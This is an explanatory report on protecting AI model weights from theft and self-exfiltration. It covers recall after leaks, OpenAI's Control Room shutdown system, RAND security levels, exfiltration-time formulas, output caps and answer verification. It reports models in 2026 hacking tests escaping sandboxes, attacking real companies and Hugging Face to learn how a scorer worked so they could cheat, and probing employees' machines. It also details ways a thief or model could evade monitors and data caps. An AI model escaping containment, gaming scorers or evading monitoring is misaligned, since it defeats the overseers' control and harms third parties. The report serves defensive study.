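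Within a week, OpenAI announced that it had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". When work restarted, OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It did not resume training the model that had got out, and instead planned a new run with better alignment training.

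By November OpenAI could stop a job much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks models across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that has to stop.
2. The job soon needs more output from the model, and asks the inference engine for it.
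3. The engine checks whether the job still has permission, finds that it does not, and refuses.

The delay arises because the engine stores permissions temporarily instead of looking each one up afresh. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests until the system recovers. The public services have a separate procedure for taking a model down.

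Thirty-five seconds is fast compared with two and a half hours, but it covers only the last step. The company first has to notice the problem and decide to act, and in September the alert alone took up to 15 minutes. Control Room also can't reach a stolen copy. It works because every request for output passes through an engine that OpenAI runs, and a thief would use a different engine that isn't connected to Control Room.

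### Two leaks that nobody could reverse

Meta and the French company Mistral AI could not recall model weights after they leaked. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that helped people download the weights, but people had already copied them and kept sharing them.

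In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. Mensch did not demand that the model be removed, and jokingly suggested that the uploader consider giving credit.

These leaks did little known harm compared with what people fear from the theft of a frontier model. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, within five months, and Mistral was already giving away other models. The leaks are better evidence of whether a developer can recall its weights than of how dangerous a leak can be. Meta wanted its files back and the law supported it, but it still could not retrieve them. If researchers had discovered a serious flaw in the original LLaMA a month after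 the leak, Meta could have published a corrected version and hoped that people would switch.

### What a delay costs on a stolen copy

Suppose a hosted model goes into service on day 0 with a flaw that makes it give bad medical advice. The developer discovers the flaw on day 30 and installs a fix on day 35, so users are at risk for 35 days. If the developer instead withdraws the model on day 30 until the fix is ready, users are at risk for 30 days and go without the model for five.

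Suppose a thief copied the weights on day 10. The fix on day 35 does not reach the copy, which keeps giving bad advice for as long as anyone runs it. If the hosted model gave 1,000 pieces of bad advice a day, it gave 35,000 before the fix. The copy might have far fewer users and give only 50 a day, but it would match that total after 700 days, and by then it may have been copied again.

The total harm from the hosted model is the daily harm multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice and fix the flaw. In this example, halving the repair time prevents two and a half days of harm, while halving the time to notice prevents 15. Neither reduces the harm from the stolen copy unless the thief repairs it. A thief might do so after reading about the flaw, and capable users of open-weight models can retrain their own copies. But each of them has to learn of the problem, care about it and know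 how to correct it.

### Why a stolen copy is also a misalignment hazard

People usually worry about stolen weights because a malicious person could use them to do harm. A stolen model could also do harm that the thief did not want. It keeps any faults it had when it was stolen, and the thief may run it without monitoring or the developer's later corrections.

The faults could be worse if the thief takes a model that is still in development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* warns that such models "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training". Some never reach the public for that reason. OpenAI abandoned the model that escaped on 20 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra that month because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent in finishing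 tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. A thief who had copied either model would still have a version that its developer judged unfit for use, and might not know why.

A thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals, and retraining might also cause new misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The retrained model gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including answers that AI should enslave humans. A version trained to comply with harmful requests showed much less of this misalignment. The danger therefore depends on what the thief trains the model to do, and training it to write malicious software would be similar to the experiment.

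In response to a misalignment incident in 2026, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, closer monitoring and further controls on access to model weights. The access controls guard against a model copying itself as well as a person stealing it.

Theft may not add much to the risk of misalignment. Stealing a model does not make it less aligned, and a government that stole one would have its own reasons to keep it from misbehaving. Without the stolen model, that government might rush to train its own with less alignment work. A thief with few chips also can't run many copies, which limits the damage. These points are somewhat reassuring if the model is well-behaved and the thief is careful, but less so if a criminal group steals an unfinished model, since such a group is unlikely to employ people who could recognise misalignment.

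### Theft and the developer's lead

Theft could also increase the risk from models that are never stolen, by leaving the leading developer less time for safety work. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend four months testing and retraining a model before building a stronger one. It would still be two months ahead afterward. If the rival steals the model and can build on it, the same four months would leave the company four months behind, and its managers would find the safety work much harder to justify.

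*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the near future, illustrates this. Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American model. When evidence later emerges that a successor is misaligned, American officials hesitate to suspend it because China is only about two months behind. As fiction, the scenario can't show that real officials would reason this way.

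The argument has three disputable premises. The first is that the developer has a substantial lead to lose. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months at hacking, and OpenAI expected that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". The leading American companies are also close to one another in capability, so a company that pauses can lose its position to a domestic competitor without any theft.

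The second premise is that developers would use a lead for safety work. OpenAI paused twice, for two weeks in the summer and again in September, but only temporarily. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work and releases without stopping. A lead can even become a reason not to slow down. Condon reported that in September President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" and argued that those who wanted them were trying to halt American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot".

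Finally, the argument assumes that rivals would let the leader use its time without interference. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a state close to a decisive advantage in AI should expect other states to sabotage its projects. They objected to a strategy that relies on one country staying far ahead, but they still wanted developers to guard weights against terrorists and other rogue actors.

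The lead-time argument is weaker than the argument about correcting flaws. Theft can shorten a lead, but a lead improves safety only if companies or governments use the extra time for safety work. Fixing a flaw in a hosted model protects its users whether or not the developer has a lead.

### When control does not help

A developer can correct only the problems it notices. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, automated tests and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways existing tests had not caught. The company then built new tests from those failures, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

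Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Later corrections therefore matter more, but a model that behaves well under observation might also escape notice after release. Monitoring systems often check the reasoning a model writes as it works, but Fortune noted research showing that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which takes up the proposals of O'Brien and colleagues, accordingly calls for continuous logging and for thresholds that trigger a correction.

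Someone also has to decide to act. A shutdown can break customers' products and send them to a competitor. In some industries people could die, which is why O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to arrange fallback systems in advance. Companies can disagree about what a problem requires. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios. Anthropic's Fable 5 case shows that a government may step in when a company declines to act, though officials can misjudge the facts or abuse the power.

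A developer can make decisions more easily if it has prepared for them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research to rank possible security improvements. The specialists ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, and a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first for importance. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but incident planning is inexpensive and would be useful even if no theft occurred.

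Control is also weaker where the weights are on a partner's premises. OpenAI does not own all the machines that run its models, and in a job advertisement it mentions cloud companies, shared data centres and other "third-party operators". A developer that rents machines may still operate the software on them, and can then update or stop the model much as it would on its own machines. A customer that runs the model on its own premises is more independent. It might postpone an update, keep an old version because its products depend on it, or let the file leak, as Mistral's customer did.

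O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers take particular care with partners who have access to weights, and that contracts with customers allow for restrictions and shutdowns. A contract gives the developer the right to demand that a partner install a patch or delete a file. To know that the partner has done so, the developer needs either an inspection or hardware that will not run the model without the developer's permission.

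## How do the protections work, and how long would a theft take?

To steal a model's weights, an outsider has to find a copy, get access to it, and move a very large file off the developer's network before anyone reacts. The table lists the main defences in roughly the order a thief would meet them, with the security level at which RAND first recommends each one, from SL2 (against opportunistic hackers) to SL4 (against routine state operations).

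| Defence | Enters at | What the developer does | Stricter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few central copies | SL2 | Keeps weights only on servers and tracks every copy | SL3: a small number of central locations, and no copying without approval |
| Narrow interfaces | SL3 | Lets staff use the weights without reading them | SL4: simple, special-purpose hardware on every outside connection |
| Two-party authorisation | SL3 | Requires a second person to approve sensitive steps | SL4: at least 24 hours to review changes to the interface code |
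| Monitoring | SL2 | Records every sensitive action | SL3: automated search for anomalies; SL4: logs that nobody can edit |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Decrypts weights only inside protected hardware | SL5: dedicated secure devices, which still need development |
| Output limits | SL3 | Caps the data that can leave some research systems | SL4: hardware that caps all outgoing data |

RAND expects the most capable attackers to know about software flaws that nobody has reported. It therefore asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 calls for two such layers, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

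### Few copies behind narrow interfaces

A thief needs only one copy, so the least protected copy determines how safe the weights are. A researcher who puts the weights on a spare server for convenience may let a thief avoid the protections on the other copies. At SL2 the developer either blocks unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3 employees can no longer make copies themselves. Anyone who needs a full copy, for instance to open a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND would give no more than 20 people the ability to make one.

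Staff still have to work with the model, and RAND described three kinds of narrow interface that make the weights hard to copy:

- **Reviewed functions.** The security team approves a small set of operations, such as sending in text and getting text back. Trusted researchers can also get functions that let them fine-tune the model without reading it.
- **Free use with a quota.** A researcher can run any code on the server that holds the weights, but very little data can leave it. RAND suggested 1 gigabyte (GB) per researcher per month, with a fixed number of accounts, such as 50.
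- **A sealed room.** Engineers can read the weights freely on machines that have no outside connection, and nobody may carry a storage device in or out.

These restrictions hinder some legitimate work. Popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users the full weights, so it fails RAND's test. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND argued that better interfaces make the number matter less, because a person who can only send requests to the model is much less dangerous than one who can read the weights.

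### Two people and a record

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections than its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how an employee gets access to the weights under these rules:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. They give a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at the time.
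4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights. RAND's 24-hour review period at SL4 guards against a thief who controls several employees' computers and uses them overnight to propose and approve a change.

Two-party approval works because two people rarely make the same mistake. Gekker and colleagues warned that this is less true when AI agents do the reviewing. Agents trained on similar data tend to have the same blind spots, and one malicious input could fool both. Human reviewers who must approve a constant stream of requests from agents may stop reading them. In 2025, Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files.

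Monitoring should catch what the approval rules miss. At SL3, software looks for sudden increases in outgoing data, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read. It totals activity for each user and across all users, because a thief may spread the work over many accounts. At SL4, the developer lists every kind of activity it understands, and anything else triggers an alert. This approach suits servers that run AI models because they do one predictable job, but customer demand varies so much that the fluctuations might hide a theft.

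A developer can also set a trap, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to open. Many of RAND's experts thought such traps were ineffective, but Anthropic uses them.

### Weights that only the hardware can decrypt

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls the machine could copy them at that moment. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by confining the decrypted weights to a protected area of the processor. That area creates its own encryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the developer has approved, and it can prove to an outside computer which code is running. The approved code decrypts the weights, computes an answer and outputs only that answer. Even an administrator of the machine should be unable to read the weights.

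RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that this technique was important, but in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important of the possible security improvements. By 2026 Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to live services, but a substantial gap remained between demonstrations and everyday use.

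Confidential computing also has a physical weakness, described in *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). On Nvidia's protected chips, access controls guard the weights in main memory, but the weights are unencrypted because decrypting them at every step would take too long. Someone who can attach a probe to the hardware might be able to read them. The protection also adds a delay of roughly 10–20%, and most models run without it. Jain and colleagues had a reason to stress these gaps, because they were presenting their own defence, which scrambles the arrangement of the weights in memory. However, RAND had already noted that confidential computing on AI chips lacked protection against physical attack.

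Gekker and colleagues proposed a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one sealed unit, with no operating system for an attacker to exploit. A complete module is probably several years away, and customers could still distil the model by training another one on its answers.

### Why a cap on outgoing data slows a thief

A thief who gets past all these defences still has to move the weights out. A page of 500 words is about 3 kilobytes, so 1 terabyte (TB) of weights is as much data as about 330 million pages. A limit on outgoing data could therefore delay a theft for years without people reading the model's output noticing it. The limit applies whether the thief is a person or the model itself.

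Anthropic introduced its first limits on the rate of outgoing data, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, with Claude Opus 4. Most of the company's more than 100 security controls for the model followed practices common at other careful companies, but this one took advantage of the unusual size of model weights. Security systems can also block outgoing traffic that looks abnormal. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and gave no figure for the cap. It expected to tighten them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights out before being detected. The work had already helped engineers understand how data was leaving the company's systems, which they had to know before they could limit it. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

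An attacker who controls a server's software may be able to switch off a software limit on outgoing data. At SL4 the developer therefore enforces the limit physically, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster. RAND suggested that no more than about 5% of the weights' size should leave in a year, though it said the right figure needed more research. At that rate, stealing all the weights would take about 20 years.

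The cap is hard to combine with a popular product. A yearly cap of five per cent of 1 TB is 50 GB, or 137 megabytes a day, which is enough to send about 4,600 people ten pages of text each. A service with 100 million such users would need roughly 22,000 separately capped systems, each with its own copy of the weights. Customers who use AI agents to write software all day would need far more than ten pages. A thief who broke into many of these systems could take a different part of the weights from each.

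RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views could be right for different systems, which may explain the disagreement. A strict cap is easily workable for a research server with a few dozen users but not for a public chatbot.

### A formula for the length of a theft

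Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how long a theft through a public service would take. They assumed that the thief already controls a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights there. Because the thief is not in the building, the weights have to leave over the network, hidden in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the thief controls. The number of days this takes is

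**T = M / (c × E × N × s)**

where:

- **T** is the time in days.
- **M** is the size of the weights in bits.
- **c** is the compression factor, so c = 16 if the thief shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size.
- **E** is the number of bits that the service sends each user per day.
- **N** is the number of accounts receiving data for the thief each day.
- **s** is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

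If a theft takes T days and the developer has a probability p of detecting it on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T.

The paper prints the numerator of the first formula as M × c, which is correct only if c is a fraction, such as the 1/32 that Brown and colleagues used in their estimates. With c = 32, the printed formula would mean that compression slows the thief down.

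Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. They assumed that the thief could run at most 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million users, before attracting attention, and could hide data in at most a tenth of the output. They set the daily chance of detection at 0.1%. The formula gives these results when the thief reaches both limits, with the chance of success in brackets:

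| What each user receives per day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| The same text and one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (over 99%) |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days (99%) | 4.4 hours (over 99%) |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours (over 99%) | 7 minutes (over 99%) |

The type of output affects the time a theft takes even more than compression does. Adding video to a text-only service makes the theft about 38,000 times faster, because legitimate video needs so much bandwidth. Brown and colleagues therefore suggested keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce speech, images and video. A thief on the language model's server would then have only a connection sized for text.

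The developer can also find and close the thief's accounts. The theft time is inversely proportional to the number of accounts, N, so closing nine-tenths of them makes the theft take ten times as long.

### How far a thief could shrink the weights

Developers already compress their models to save money, but a compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief can compress the weights much further, because the file doesn't have to work until the thief has restored it elsewhere with extra training.

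Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. The restored model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model compressed to the same size with a leading conventional method scored 23.5%, no better than guessing. A model with random weights also scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the restored model's abilities must have survived in the compressed file.

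The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about 14-fold. At 0.58 bits per weight, or about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fared worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per weight, which is only about 10-fold compression. But it was retrained much less, on just 50 million tokens, so a thief with more computing power might recover more of its ability.

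Brown and colleagues based their most alarming compression figures, 100-fold and higher, on how closely the restored weights matched the originals. For Llama-3-70B, they found very little error even at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. They did not have the resources to test whether the model could still answer questions. Their measurements suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would be bad news for frontier developers. But a low average error doesn't guarantee a capable model, and the best-tested result comes from a model about a thousand times smaller than the largest ones now in use.

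The saving also depends on the original format. Kimi K3's weights are four bits each, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would shrink the file by a factor of about 3.5. RAND recommended in 2024 that developers assume four-bit weights when they set output limits, and then add a margin of at least a factor of ten below the file's actual size. It also warned that for some models, part of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

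That margin matters even for limits that look very safe. Under RAND's SL4 cap of 5% a year, 16-fold compression would cut the time needed to steal 1 TB of weights from 20 years to 15 months. If 50 researchers conspired and each used a full monthly quota of 1 GB, the theft would take 20 months without compression and a little over five weeks with it.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to steal by changing the weights. Extra training to make a model less compressible increased its compressed size by only 3–10%. They also examined an older proposal to keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could undo this fairly easily for a single layer, but rebuilding an entire model seemed much harder. Neither method looks strong enough to replace a cap on outgoing data.

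### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can slow a thief without restricting customers by reducing *s*, the share of the output that can carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by recomputing some of the model's answers.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same prompt and seed, the model should give almost the same answer again. This makes it possible to check the server's honesty:

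1. The service records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the records at random and recomputes what the model should have written.
3. Tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose with that seed count as suspicious, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

The two versions don't always match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could differ without any tampering. A careful thief could hide data only in those differences.

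Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's information capacity without failing the check, so they concluded that a theft would take at least 200 times longer. To avoid overstating the defence, they calculated the 0.5% by assuming that the thief could exploit every choice the check would accept.

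The check also takes fairly little compute, because the trusted server needs to check only a sample of the traffic. It can also examine all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which is typically three to ten times more efficient than writing them one after another.

The paper states two of its figures inconsistently. It gives the daily traffic in its main example as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. At that rate a 1 TB model would take eight days to move, but the paper says about one day, so the unit must be gigabytes. The false-positive rate is below 10⁻² (one in 100) in the abstract but below 10⁻²% (one in 10,000) in the list of contributions. Out of a million honest items, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms, probably too many for a security team to investigate, while the second would allow up to 100, which a team could probably handle.

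The 200-fold slowdown also holds only if a thief could fill all the traffic with stolen data when there is no check. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief could use at most a tenth of it, in which case the slowdown would be closer to 20-fold.

The method works only if the thief can't tamper with the records, predict which answers the developer will check, or take over the trusted server. Someone who has already broken into the main servers might be able to take over the trusted server too, so Rinberg and colleagues suggested keeping it almost entirely offline. The check detects a theft but doesn't stop it unless the developer holds back each answer until it passes.

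### A worked example

Suppose a service has 1 TB of weights and sends out 1,000 GB of data a day, all of which reaches the thief. Suppose also that the developer has a 2% chance of noticing the theft each day.

| Situation | Stolen data per day | Days needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,000 GB | 1 | 98% |
| Only 0.5% of traffic can carry hidden data | 5 GB | 200 | 2% |
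| The same, after 16-fold compression | 5 GB | 12.5 | 78% |

Compressing the weights undoes most of the protection the check provides. To return the chance of success to 2%, the developer would have to reduce the hidden data by another factor of 16 or raise its daily chance of detection from 2% to about 28%. If the weights were already in a four-bit format and the thief compressed them to 1.15 bits per weight, the theft would take about 57 days and have a 31% chance of success.

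The example favors the thief in one respect, because most answers on a real service go to honest customers. If only 0.2% of the traffic reached the thief's accounts, even the compressed theft would take 17 years.

The 2% used here for *p*, the daily chance of detection, is only an illustration and may be too high. Nobody has measured the real value. With the 0.1% that Brown and colleagues assumed, a thief would have an 82% chance of completing even the 200-day theft. Slowing a thief down helps much more if someone is likely to notice during the extra time.

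Slowing a theft can make the stolen model less valuable. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag behind the leading models by four to seven months at hacking, so a criminal who needs 200 days to steal a model might end up with one that hacks no better than a model available for free. The delay limits misuse even if the developer never discovers the theft, but it only postpones the developer's loss of control.

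### Marking each copy

If the weights leak, the developer needs to know which copy they came from. Brown and colleagues considered forensic watermarks the most attractive of the defences they tested because they need few resources and work reasonably well. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights in each copy that together encode when the copy was in use and in which data centre or on which server. If the weights later turn up elsewhere, the developer can decode the watermark, find the security hole and perhaps take legal action.

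Marking one layer of a small model with a code took a tenth of a second. The code was still fully readable after the researchers retrained the model on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. Stealing a compressed copy of the model might also damage the code, since restoring the compressed model in their main experiment took a billion tokens of retraining, about 800 times as many.

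The developer has to get hold of the stolen weights to read the mark. That is easy if an activist publishes them, but unlikely if an intelligence agency keeps them on its own computers.

### Thefts that avoid the network

All these estimates assume the weights leave as hidden data in the model's answers. Someone who can carry a drive holding the weights out of the building avoids the cap, the recomputed answers and the 200-day wait. Brown and colleagues excluded thieves with physical access, and Rinberg and colleagues excluded physical theft and side channels, which are unintended signals such as changes in timing or power use.

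For SL3, RAND recommends regular searches of data centres for unauthorised devices. For SL4, it recommends banning laptops, phones and USB sticks from the area around the weights. Two-party approval makes it harder for an employee to steal the weights alone, but two employees could work together, or one could deceive the other. Anthropic's 2025 standard was not meant to protect against employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

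The formula also uses the same daily chance of detection however fast the thief works. But a thief who moves more data or uses more accounts is easier to spot, and compressing the weights on the developer's own servers takes computing power, which someone might notice. The shortest times in the estimates therefore probably exaggerate the thief's chances. However, Rinberg and colleagues pointed out that a thief who controlled 10,000 servers could take a small piece from each and finish before any human could respond. An automatic limit could still slow that theft because it works without a human response.

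## Do defences against thieves also contain a model that tries to copy itself?

A cap on outgoing data slows any transfer of the weights, whether a spy, a bribed employee or the model itself starts it. Many defences against thieves therefore also apply to self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. They offer much less protection against a misaligned model that stays on those systems.

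### What a model would have to do

A running model can't recite its weights, just as a person can't list the connections in their own brain. The inference engine reads the weights file, and the model only takes in and produces data such as text. To copy itself, a model working as an agent would have to:

1. reach the stored file through the software tools that the developer lets it use;
2. move the file off the network before anyone stops the transfer;
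3. find chips that can run it, and either pay for them or take them over;
4. keep the copy running once the developer starts looking for it.

A model trying to copy itself, like a human thief, has to reach the weight file and move it, so narrow interfaces, approvals and output limits hinder both. Unlike an intelligence agency, a model doesn't already have chips to run the weights on or somewhere to hide them, though one that can break into other companies' servers might find chips there.

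### Shared rules for theft and escape

Anthropic (2023) treated theft and escape as one problem in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to add protections as its models became more capable. The policy separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model, from "containment risks", which come from "merely possessing" one. Its two examples of containment risk were a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping by itself during internal use.

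A model reached the third level of Anthropic's policy if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could replicate itself. In either case, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model and expensive for states to do so, and it promised to pause training if its security fell behind. But the policy measured that security only against human attackers. The replication test also assumed that nobody would try to stop the model, so passing it did not show that the model could defeat the company's defences.

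The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* went further in March 2026. It called misaligned or compromised models that might sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves "a distinct form of insider threat", and judged that the defences against them "substantially overlap" with those against states. Its design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas of a network that has no outside connection. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and critical operations need two people's approval. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent a theft even if every other defence fails. Research experiments carried out by AI models run on separate machines outside the enclaves.

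The first version of the standard contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though the drafters expect to address the threat more directly later. This is a large gap, because they wrote the standard mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, where models would do much of the work inside the perimeter. The standard has five levels of vetting for employees, with interviews and reference checks at the highest level, but nothing equivalent for models.

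The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also found that many of the same tools can detect both models that an attacker has tampered with and models that are misaligned. However, misalignment can arise in training without any attacker, so a developer can't assume that keeping attackers out will keep its models trustworthy. Misalignment may also get worse as models become more capable.

### Harm without moving the weights

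Anthropic's later risk assessments show how small a part of the problem self-exfiltration is. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's wider *Risk Report* (2026) from February both have an appendix on weight security, and both examine eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Only one is self-exfiltration. In the other seven, a model could:

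- do deliberately poor work across safety research;
- sabotage particular safety projects;
- plant backdoors in code to help later models;
- poison later models' training data;
- keep unauthorised copies of itself running on the company's own machines;
- sabotage research at other AI companies that use it;
- manipulate decisions in governments that use it.

None of these requires sending a terabyte over the network, so an output limit would not prevent them. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It had found no sign of dangerous goals that persisted across situations, and considered the model very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. This assessment covers one model at one time and comes from the company that sells it.

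Models also have access that few thieves get. Anthropic's staff were using Opus 4.6 widely for research, training, security and safeguards. A model that writes or reviews security code could weaken it, by accident or on purpose. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, calls conventional cyber security necessary against outside attacks but argues that it "cannot be the answer to the problem of AI insiders". Lawfare compares such insiders to Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI and the CIA. A trusted insider who understands how an institution checks its people can influence what the checks find.

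So far, misbehaviour inside companies has mostly been less dramatic. OpenAI replayed some tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved, this time with better monitoring. In one case the monitoring missed, the model found that a resource had disappeared and started exploring its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI rated the incident low severity.

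### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. Developers run these tests to learn how much a model could help a criminal, and they switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability.

OpenAI's case is the only one of these in which the models are known to have broken out of a sealed environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in a software service inside the environment and used it to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked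 so they could cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that supported the test environments.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company's system for monitoring models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

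The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three cases. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

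- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

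On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had mostly blamed the faulty set-up because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

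Meta and Google had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed Meta's case to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. A report quoted by Willison says Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. The SL5 drafters thank Irregular staff among their contributors, so expertise in protecting weights did not prevent mistakes in the tests.

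### Did any weights leave?

Anthropic said that in its first three cases Claude neither exfiltrated itself nor deliberately tried to escape. OpenAI's summary describes agents taking credentials and private data but no attempt to copy a model's weights. In the Meta and Google cases, the reported harm was intrusion into other companies' systems.

This is weak evidence that weight security can contain a determined model, because these models were trying to complete a test and did not need their own weights to do so. Anthropic also ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

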